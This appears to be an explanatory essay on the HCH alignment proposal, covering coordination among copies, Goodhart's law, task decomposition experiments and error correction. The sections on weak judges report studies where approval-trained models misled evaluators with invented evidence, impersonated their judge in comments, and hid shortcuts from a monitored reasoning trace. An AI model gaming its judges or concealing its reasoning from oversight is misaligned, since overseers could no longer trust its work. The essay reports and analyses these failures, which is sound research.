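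Copies of Hugh start with a common language and need no translators. They also share everything Hugh associates with a word, which no company dictionary could provide. But his vocabulary suits his own life, not the work of a particular branch. He may have a dozen precise words for kinds of bread but only "safe" to describe whether something might harm a child. A branch that works on road safety or an unfamiliar area of mathematics will need new terms, and copies in other branches won't understand its reports unless it explains those terms. In the model, a listener knows when a word is vague and checks what it means, but the copy that took "safe" to mean a low burglary rate didn't know it needed to check.

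Training could reduce the problem. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who replied to Wentworth's post, pointed out that training people to follow an elaborate protocol takes longer the more people there are, while a single model has to be trained only once, however many roles it fills. A month's training for each of the buyer's 192,000 staff would take 16,000 years of working time, compared with one month if they were all copies. Shah expected many copies of himself to do much better than one, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it.

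Wentworth accepted this point, though he accepted few others in the thread. He said that if HCH depends on well-rehearsed protocols, its supporters should make them central to their proposals and prioritize testing them on people. He also thought a small team of his copies would do far better than he could alone. He and Shah therefore disagree mainly about very large trees, where the protocol has to cover situations that nobody rehearsed.

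### Conflict and information

Sorting the costs of organisation by cause shows how much of Wei Dai's argument survives:

| Cost | Cause | What happens among copies with one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for idleness, haggling, padding budgets | Conflict | Disappears |
| Failed trades because people misstate their costs | Conflict and private information | Disappears, though copies still have to find out the costs |
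| Tracing a bad result to its source | Both | Easier without deliberate distortion, but still difficult |
| Settling on compatible methods | Information | Easier when copies should act alike, harder when they should act differently |
| Delay | Information | Remains, but grows slowly and matters only if the facts are changing |
| Getting hard problems to someone who can solve them | Knowledge | Harder, because nobody knows more than anybody else |
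| Explaining what words mean | Language | Small at first, larger once branches develop their own ideas |

Wei Dai is right that a shared goal removes many organizational problems, including most of those that economists have studied in detail, but Wentworth is also right that others remain even without bad motives. Nobody has measured what share of real firms' problems comes from conflicting goals. Start-ups of twenty people can't settle the question, because their members also differ in knowledge and language in ways that copies would not.

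How much a shared goal would fix probably depends on the task. For the house-buyer, free labour can deal with most of the remaining problems, because the buyer can put a price on many wishes and the copies can send up addresses for others to inspect. In research at the limit of Hugh's understanding, a copy may have no short summary to send, no expert to send it to and no word yet for what it has found.

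## What happens when answers are judged by someone who knows less?

A parent in HCH often knows too little to judge a reply directly, so it will rely partly on features that are easy to see, such as confidence, length, fluency and agreement with what it expected. These can be a fair guide, because Hugh probably writes more confidently about things he has checked. But a measure stops tracking what it measured once people use it to decide what to select or reward, a principle known as *Goodhart's law*.

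### Where the pressure comes from

In pure HCH, when a parent asks one copy and uses the reply, the reply may be wrong, but nothing has selected for errors that look convincing. That selection happens only when the parent asks several copies and keeps the answer that impresses it most. Collman's proposal to send one question to many teams has this effect, because some copy then has to decide which team to believe. A parent can avoid choosing between answers if they can be averaged, as estimates of a house price can, but this doesn't work for proofs.

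Iterated amplification adds further pressure if developers train the model for approval, as in max-HCH, but not if they only train it to imitate. This pressure builds up with each round.

Managers in a real office choose between proposals and reward the people who wrote them. Their staff have careers, so they have years to learn what impresses a manager and a reason to use that knowledge.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

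Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which could affect the search for a house.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because selecting for a high score also selects for error. The neighbourhood with the best report out of 6,000 is probably good, but its researcher also probably made mistakes in its favour. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

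In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure works over the usual range but fails at the extremes. A low burglary rate usually suggests a safe area, but the lowest rate in the city may be in a warehouse district with hardly any homes to burgle.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure without changing what it was supposed to indicate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. If the parent therefore demands a thousand words on every neighbourhood, it will get longer reports with no more information.

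The fourth mechanism, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires someone with different aims. An estate agent who knows that buyers check the distance to the nearest park might call a traffic island a park. No copy of Hugh would do this, but the copies have to rely on what estate agents publish. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where a reward creates the opposing aim. In one story, which they say may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Training a model on approval resembles the cobra bounty, because it rewards the model for producing approval by any means that works.

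Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, so they can occur among copies with perfect intentions.

### The best-looking of a hundred answers

Suppose a parent has 100 answers to the same question. Let *Q* be an answer's true quality and *E* the parent's error in judging it. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. The parent sees only the score

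*S* = *Q* + *E*,

and takes the answer with the highest score.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is about 2.51 on average. Scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so they are √2 times as spread out, and the winning score averages about 2.51 × 1.414 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the score, so the winning answer's quality averages half of that, or about 1.77. This is much better than the average of 0 for a random answer, but worse than the 2.51 the parent would average if it could see quality directly.

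A less knowledgeable parent picks a worse answer and rates it more highly. If the parent's errors have a standard deviation of 3, the winning answer's score rises to 7.93 and its actual quality falls to 0.79.

These results assume that very large errors almost never happen. The last column below replaces the bell curve of errors with a Cauchy distribution, which has *heavy tails*. About one error in sixteen is above 10 or below −10.

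| Answers compared | Score the parent sees | Quality it gets | Quality if errors have heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.01 |

When the judge's errors have heavy tails, comparing five answers helps, but comparing a hundred is hardly better than picking one at random. Among a hundred answers, at least one will probably have a huge error in its favour, and it will win whatever its quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more generally that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, raising the score required for acceptance eventually brings the average quality of accepted answers back to where it started. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average keeps rising.

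Kwa and colleagues also examined two *reward models*, which are programs trained to score answers as people would. The models' scores mostly seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring, but the researchers doubted that errors are independent of quality.

Picking the answer that scores best can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing a measure too far is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a worked example of the strong kind, in which the measure greatly overrates one poor answer. A random answer has an average true value of 0.31. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers raises the average to about 0.68, but as the number of candidates grows towards 4,096, the poor answer nearly always wins and the average falls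 towards 0.10.

A parent can partly protect itself by discounting the scores it sees. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. In the bell-curve case, the parent should halve every score. This makes its expectations accurate, but it will still choose the same answer because the ranking doesn't change. In the heavy-tailed case, the parent should prefer a moderate score to a very high one, since an answer that scores 2 or 3 has an expected quality of about 0.7, while one that scores 40 has an expected quality of 0.05. But to apply this rule, the parent has to know how large its own errors can be, and it may not know that for an unfamiliar subject.

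### Selection at every level

Suppose each parent picks the best-looking of ten answers and passes it up to a parent that does the same. If every level judges by the same features and makes the same errors, two levels of selection are equivalent to picking the best-looking of 100 answers, and three levels to picking the best-looking of 1,000. The lower rows of the table then apply, even though no copy compared more than ten answers.

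If each level made independent errors, two levels would give a quality of about 1.9 with bell-curve errors, slightly above 1.77. With heavy tails, they would give about 0.8 instead of 0.06, because an answer that fools one judge by chance seldom fools the next. Copies of Hugh can get some of this benefit by examining different evidence, but the same style of writing impresses them all, so a false idea that persuades one copy is likely to persuade its parent and could spread up the tree.

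Errors can also lean in a particular direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied what happens when an asker reveals a false belief and then takes the best-scoring of *N* answers. Let *g* be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let *U* be the fraction of possible answers that score no higher. Selection changes the rate of agreement by

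*N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1)),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if *g* and *U*^(*N*−1) tend to be high together. As *N* grows, *U*^(*N*−1) becomes tiny for all but the top answers, so only those matter. For example, suppose a parent mentions that Eastfield seems safe, and 30 per cent of possible replies agree. If 60 per cent of the replies that score in the top hundredth agree, taking the best of several hundred will push the rate of agreement towards 60 per cent. The effect almost disappears if the copies are sure of their answer whatever the parent believes.

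So an easy precaution is for the parent to keep its expectations out of the question. But the parent's reasons for asking often reveal what it expects, and the child needs those reasons to understand the question's purpose.

### Effort follows the reward

Goodhart's law also affects work that nobody measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs with several parts, some easier to measure than others. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may sacrifice quality to produce more. If the factory then checks quality too, workers may neglect the machines.

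The argument needs only a small model. A worker spends effort *t*₁ on a task the employer can measure and *t*₂ on one it can't. The employer pays *α* for each unit of the first, and the work costs the worker *C*, which depends only on total effort. The worker chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

*αt*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

Moving an hour from the second task to the first takes no extra effort and earns the worker more money, so *t*₂ falls to zero however small *α* is. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when part of the output is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Incentives for one task become less desirable as the other tasks become harder to measure.

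The copy investigating Eastfield has one task that is easy to measure, finding the burglary rate, and one that is harder to measure, noticing the four-lane road. A parent can count the figures in a report but not the omissions. If training rewards the model for writing reports with many figures, it has no reason to spend time looking at the map.

In the same model, when the employer and the worker have the same objective, the employer gets the best possible result without incentive pay. Pure HCH is close to this case, so adding a rating system to a tree of willing copies could make its answers worse by encouraging the copies to focus on what the ratings cover.

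If developers do need rewards, they could separate the work as Holmström and Milgrom suggest, putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For example, they could reward one model for accurate burglary figures and train a second only to imitate Hugh as he looks for anything the first has missed.

### Models trained by weaker judges

These effects appear when developers train language models on approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people are predicted to approve. Human evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words), or ten minutes to check a computer program.

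After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41 per cent. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Much like a parent in HCH, these evaluators had a few minutes to judge work on material they didn't have time to read.

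The models were small and are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging which solutions were correct. The researchers had the right answers but kept them out of the training. As training went on, the judge's approval rose, while accuracy improved at first and then fell.

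The model had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30 per cent through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had described such manipulation as unlikely for the models of 2022, but warned that later ones might manipulate their judges.

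*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, when acting as judges, sometimes marked a response as correct when it contained only an opening such as "Solution".

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic, a second copy of the model that argued against each solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the training used the right answers, and it no longer fell after its peak. This supports Collman's idea of teams that criticise each other. But in early trials the critic learned to exploit the judge, winning nearly every argument by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. That limit prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

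Parents can less reliably catch bad answers by reading a child's working as well as its conclusion if training also judges the working. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

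The run was not part of any released model, and one small run can't show how large the effect usually is. But it suggests that parents should not mark a child down for admitting to a guess. A pure HCH tree has an advantage here because Hugh's copies gain nothing by hiding a shortcut, but it loses that advantage if a parent asks ten copies and discards the replies that sound unsure.

### Recognising an expert

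Wentworth thinks a more basic problem than bad measures is that people who know little about a subject often can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake. They could ask someone else, but they probably also lack the knowledge to judge who is good at recognising experts. Adding more advisers only repeats the problem. Wentworth concludes that unlimited labour can't help, because people can't delegate this kind of judgement.

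No copy of Hugh starts out more expert than the others, so the problem arises with outside sources and with branches of the tree that have worked out something new. Suppose two surveys disagree about whether Eastfield will flood. If Hugh can't tell which surveyor is competent by reading the surveys and forming an impression, a thousand copies of him doing the same thing can't tell either.

The main reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Few people could quickly find the factors of 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Someone who couldn't have found a proof may still be able to check each step. A parent can then accept work from a source it has no reason to trust. Parents can also test experts instead of judging their manner. For example, copies could compare where each surveyor predicted floods twenty years ago with where it flooded, without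 knowing any hydrology.

Collman sees no strong reason to expect a careful tree to give a wrong answer when it could admit its limits and offer some useful suggestions. That seems plausible if the tree doesn't select answers by how good they look. Such selection favors a confident forecast over "I can't tell which survey is right", because the forecast is more impressive.

How well the main reply works depends on the question. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide only whether the final answer was right, so a judge that noticed a flaw in the reasoning might still have to solve the problem itself, because flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer. A critic they trained using the correct answers learned to tell good solutions from bad ones, but made slow progress when its task was to convince the weaker judge. This gives Wentworth's regress some experimental support, since a competent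 adviser was available and the judge often failed to recognise that the adviser was right.

Omissions are especially hard to check. A parent can confirm Eastfield's burglary rate in a minute, but to confirm that the report has left out nothing important, the parent would have to repeat the investigation. Checking takes little work when an answer comes with evidence that a copy can examine piece by piece, such as the steps of a proof.

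## Can hard problems be divided into short tasks?

A person can check a proof one step at a time because someone else has already divided it into steps. HCH has to divide problems itself, and Wentworth's main objection is that good divisions are rare. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether hard problems can be divided into short tasks, first with volunteers who had a few minutes each and later with language models.

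### Clicks and thermometers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains what makes something easy to divide into parts, using the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one in about 500 attempts.

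The faulty safe suits HCH because a parent can give each dial to a different child, and the children don't need to know what the others are doing. With a sound safe, a billion copies would each have to try about fifty billion combinations, which would take 1,600 years at one per second. Ideal HCH has enough copies to open the sound safe anyway, but no real version would. Simon compares the clicks to partial results that a problem-solver can recognise as progress, such as a useful lemma.

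Few problems divide as cleanly as the faulty safe, so Simon also defined a weaker property. A system is *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with the interactions inside each part. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, while the differences between rooms take days to disappear. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The system is nearly decomposable if *r*ᵢⱼ is large only for cubicles in the same room and is at most some small number ε for cubicles in different rooms.

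Simon concludes that each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Over that longer period, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building. HCH needs the first property so that a child can work alone for fifteen minutes, and the second so that its parent can manage with a short summary.

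Simon says that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems are nearly decomposable, but that such systems are common in nature because complex things evolve much faster if they can be assembled from parts that are already stable. This is a good reason to expect near-decomposability in organisms, and perhaps in empires, but not in an open mathematical question or an AI system's proposed plan, which didn't evolve that way.

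### Two knobs and one thermostat

Wentworth's essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* begins with a fridge that belonged to the design writer Don Norman. It had a freezer and a fresh food compartment, with a control for each, but only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either control changed both temperatures.

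Suppose a parent gives each control to a different copy, and the copies take turns correcting their own compartments. Changing one compartment by a degree changes the other by *k* degrees. After each copy has had a turn, the error is *k*² times what it was. If *k* is 0.1, an error of 5 degrees shrinks to a twentieth of a degree in one round. If *k* is 0.9, the copies need 19 rounds to bring it below a tenth of a degree, and if *k* is 1 or more, they never will. A single copy who understood the mechanism could work out both settings together.

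Wentworth calls anything that translates between two structures an *interface*, such as the controls that connect a fridge's mechanism to what its owner wants. In a divided problem, the interface is whatever the people working on one part need to know about the others. He infers that good interfaces to complicated systems are scarce from how much people pay for them. Tax accountants, contract lawyers and programmers earn their pay largely by translating what clients want into the terms of a system the clients don't understand. High pay could also reflect long training or professional licensing, so this evidence is only suggestive.

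He also describes a designer who asked an engineer to put something at the top of a web page without moving anything else. They argued for half an hour before finding out that the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down. Two copies of Hugh would have avoided this argument because they would be used to the same software. But they would still struggle with the fridge, because the machine itself causes the difficulty.

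### When abstractions leak

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made a similar argument from his experience of engineering teams. He accepts that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but says they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of what the others know. He attributes this to *leaky abstractions*. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets someone use a part without knowing how it works, and it leaks when the hidden details turn out to matter.

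For example, Byrnes found that the best way to fix a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm. A problem with a chip might be solved by noticing that users didn't quite need what the team had assumed. He wasn't the best person on the team at any of these jobs, but such solutions were hard to see unless one person knew about all the jobs. Byrnes concludes that 100 people with a tenth of the time each could not replace the team of ten. The number of pairs who might need to explain something to each other would rise from 45 to 4,950, and everybody would have less time to listen.

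Copies of Hugh would start with less to explain, but in weak HCH the copy working on the laser can't ask about the algorithm at all.

### Assembly lines and petrol

Some work clearly divides well. On an assembly line, workers who each do one small job can build a car that none of them could design. Competitive markets coordinate even more people, most of whom never meet. Wentworth gives the example of petrol, which a buyer can order by stating the type, quantity, place and time, because existing standards cover everything else. He contrasts this with hiring someone for intellectual work, where the buyer often can't say exactly what they want or recognise it when they get it.

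Both examples depend on an interface that someone designed before the work began. An inspector can measure a door against its specification without seeing the rest of the car, and a motorist can buy a litre of petrol without visiting the refinery. These jobs also recur so often that designers can spend years working out how to divide them. HCH has this advantage in house-hunting, where the buyer can reuse one list of features for all 6,000 neighbourhoods. But a parent with a new research question has fifteen minutes to invent a division that may never be useful again.

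Someone objected to Wentworth that companies obviously achieve things that individuals can't, then wondered whether big companies work on divisible problems by definition, since otherwise they wouldn't have hired so many people. If so, their success is little evidence that problems in general can be divided. Wentworth accepts that some problems divide, but he asks whether people could solve alignment without meeting any subproblem where dividing it would make them miss something crucial. That standard is reasonable for a proof but too strict for a task like choosing a house.

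Another commenter guessed that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, based on a handful of mostly programming projects with up to about 100 people. By that rule, the three million years of labour in cousin_it's tree would equal only about 91 years of one person's work. The rule is unreliable for groups so much larger than 100 people, but 91 years is still far longer than anyone spends on a question.

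### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran its first large test of *factored cognition*, the idea of solving a hard problem by dividing it into many small tasks, with each worker seeing only part of it. Goldhaber and Evans describe a game based on an idea of Buck Shlegeris's in *Solving math problems by relay*. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player then took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the answer.

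Together, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code, which nobody could find in ten minutes. Another chain's answer was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million.

Four out of 40 is a better result than it sounds, because many chains stopped before they had used as much time as one person might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay's 48 hours averaged 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the 40 problems had no more than five players. The results aren't enough to tell how much slower the relay was, and Goldhaber and Evans say only that it was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

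The players' accounts are more informative. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document and needed their whole ten-minute turn to read it. They made the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Another participant told Wentworth that the document was mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thinks this basically matches the official write-up, though the write-up also describes three players solving a problem by building quickly on each other's work.

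Wentworth considers the relay's failure predictable, but Rohin Shah, who is much more optimistic about teams of copies, also expected it to go badly. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that on a harder puzzle, which might take one person five hours, a relay would take more than 50 times as long. That would mean over 1,500 players, and he thought the relay might never finish. For a 45-minute problem, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. He now says that he would have been significantly more optimistic with thirty minutes per player. Since both a sceptic and an optimist expected the relay to fail, its failure is little reason to prefer either view.

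The length of a turn matters because each player has to read the notes and update them. If this takes eight minutes, a player with ten minutes has two left for new work, so the problem takes five times as long, while someone with an eight-hour day loses less than 2 per cent. If the notes took twelve minutes, ten-minute players would never finish, however many took part, while the eight-hour player would lose only 2.5 per cent. Harder problems need longer notes, so the real difference would be smaller, but the relay was still a harsh test. It doesn't show how Christiano's copies would do with a day each, especially if they had practised together.

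The relay also differed from HCH in structure. Players worked one after another on one shared document, and every player could see the whole problem. In 2019 Ought moved to software called Mosaic, in which the work forms a tree and each worker sees only one subtask.

### One step of an argument

Ought then asked workers to judge an expert's argument in pieces instead of solving a problem in pieces, which should be easier if checking is easier than producing. Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

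Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, using 2,722 individual judgments. When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected the other 14 true claims. Its overall accuracy was 69 per cent. After seeing the data, Ought had chosen the most favourable rule for combining the judgments. With other rules, accuracy fell to 59 or 55 per cent, because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

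The mistakes resemble those in the house search. One false claim, that a film featured a group of high-school activists, was supported by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made it clear that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation was enough to show this. In eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted under one rule, they had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. The opposing expert often couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and quotations can't show what the review leaves out.

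Some true claims failed because the evidence for them was spread too thinly. For example, a reviewer may show that a film is good through a paragraph of description, even though no single sentence is much evidence of its quality. Dividing the paragraph destroys the evidence, which comes only from reading the sentences together.

In Ought's experiments, two-level arguments did slightly better than one-level ones, but the difference was too small to show that adding levels helps. Ought hoped that larger trees, and rebuttals that could include explanations, would improve these results. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai wrote that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and asked whether there had been any more.

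### A novel in pieces

OpenAI tried division on a much larger scale with a language model, in a project that had Christiano as one of its two managers. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at a time. A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left.

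Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* describes how the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven totaling 692 words, and finally one of 116 words.

At each step the model received the text it had to summarise and as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. This gave it some information about what had already happened in the story, but none about what would happen later. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them. They judged each summary only against the text the model was given, even if that text was itself a summary. A higher-level summary was therefore not marked down for omitting a murder that a lower-level summary had left out.

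Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15 per cent scored 5, scores that some human-written summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones. They often read like lists of events, and the whole-book summaries scored lower than the individual steps that produced them, because mistakes accumulated from step to step.

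Missing context caused some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about details that become important only later, as in a mystery, and about love or resentment that builds through hints too small for any chapter summary to include. Ought's film reviews posed the same difficulty.

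A model that could read the whole novel at once could avoid the mistake about the dance, so the experiment partly reflects GPT-3's limits. It also didn't test the hardest part of HCH, deciding how to divide the task, because a program made all the divisions. In the discussion under *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3*, a commenter who had worked on the project said the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated divisions.

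### Models that call themselves

More recent systems let the model choose how to divide its work. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores a long text outside the model and at first gives the model little more than the text's length and opening words. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other copies of a model, then stores their answers until it needs them. This resembles the pointers in strong HCH. The method is recursive because the copies can divide their own pieces in the same way, up to a set number of levels.

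Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini doing the delegated work, and the open model Qwen3-Coder. One task required labelling nearly every entry in a long list and counting the labels. A second required comparing nearly every pair of entries, and a third consisted of questions about large collections of computer code. The scores are out of 100:

| Task | Model alone | Code but no delegation | One level of delegation | Two levels | Three levels |
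|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Pairs, GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Computer code, GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Labels, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Computer code, Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Much of the improvement came from storing the text outside the model, without any delegation. On the questions about computer code, this raised GPT-5's score from 24 to 58, and the best level of delegation added only 8 points. Delegation helped GPT-5 most on the two list tasks, which, like the house search, require the same small job for every entry or pair. These are also the tasks where it is easiest to see how to divide the work.

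Extra levels usually helped GPT-5 and often harmed Qwen3-Coder. Zhang and colleagues explain that Qwen3-Coder often made errors in its code, and that letting its copies delegate as well spread the errors. On a fourth task, searching 1,000 documents, however, a second level raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 44.7 to 68.0. A smaller replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), found a similar danger with other models. One level of delegation raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on the labelling task from 0 to 42.1 per cent, but with two levels the models kept creating more subtasks. On a task that only required finding a phrase in a long text, recursion reduced DeepSeek's accuracy from 100 to 70 per cent and increased the time from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Each result came from a single run of 20 examples, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference in time is too large to be due to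 chance.

Models delegate better with practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model delegating work. Although the examples came from unrelated tasks, the small model's scores improved by a median of 28 per cent and it worked more than three times as fast. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to divide problems in an arrangement even closer to weak HCH, where a copy sees only its own subproblem and returns only its answer. The training results support Shah's expectation that copies would do much better once they had practised a protocol, which the relay's players had not done.

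Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of subproblems that depend on each other. It solved 38.7 per cent of them alone and 50.6 per cent when it could delegate. With delegation, its chess score rose from 36.6 to 93.0 per cent, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 and its computer science score from 40.4 to 11.0. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, its scores rose to 32.0 per cent in mathematics, 46.0 in computer science and 65.6 overall.

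The model and its copies were the same with and without the hints, so much of the difficulty in mathematics and computer science lay in finding a good division. This supports Wentworth's view that good divisions are scarce, but it also shows that a model can benefit greatly from one. The hints came from people who already knew that the problems consisted of smaller ones. HCH would have to find the division itself, and nobody knows beforehand whether an open research question has a good one.

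## Can the hierarchy correct its own mistakes?

A badly divided question or a wrong answer does little harm if another copy finds and corrects it. Real organisations can only do as much checking as they can afford, but ideal HCH has unlimited free labour and could check everything many times. In 2021 Joe Collman and John Wentworth argued about whether such checking would prevent bureaucratic failures in HCH.

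### Ninety-nine per cent on checking

Collman accepted most of Wentworth's account of why bureaucracies fail, but thought it mainly showed that HCH would be inefficient. The tree could spend more than 99 per cent of its time making its answers robust, which would mean adding another 19 million copies to check the work of the house-buyer's 192,000. He pictured the tree working more like science than like an office, with rival teams criticising each other and failing more often than they succeeded. Copies could also ask their parents about anything ambiguous.

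Wentworth replied that no amount of checking can fix some mistakes. If the top copy's question doesn't convey what the person wants, nobody below can correct it, because only the person at the top knows what they meant. A copy can ask its parent for clarification, but it has reason to only if it suspects a misunderstanding. The person at the top also has to decide to spend so much effort on checking, and then make that effort useful. Wentworth considers getting reliable work out of a giant bureaucracy a rare skill, even on simple tasks.

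Ought also warns that a mistake by the person at the top spoils the whole answer, and suggests some partial remedies. Designers could keep each copy's notes open after it has answered, so that later copies can improve them. Any change would prompt a revision of the answers that relied on those notes. A copy could also call up a record of the entire tree and ask other copies to look for faults in it. But no copy can read more than a tiny part of that record, so the copies would have to divide the inspection among themselves, and if they are bad at dividing large tasks, they will probably be bad at dividing this one.

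### Questions that nobody asked

Wentworth complained that whenever someone finds a problem with HCH, its defenders say that the people inside can just do something about it. He inferred that HCH depends on a long, unwritten list of things those people must do, and he wanted to see the list in advance to judge whether HCH would work. If HCH were asked to write the list, each copy would have to ask other copies which questions to ask, and he saw no reason why the copies at the end of this chain would leave nothing out.

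Collman agreed that the list exists, and said this was why HCH has a person in it. Anyone who could write down everything the person must do probably wouldn't need the person. He was imagining a hand-picked team with good tools rather than an average clerk. He was "pretty confident" that such a team could solve these problems given a couple of weeks and access to their own HCH. He would have liked more certainty, but doubted that any scheme relying on human judgement could provide it.

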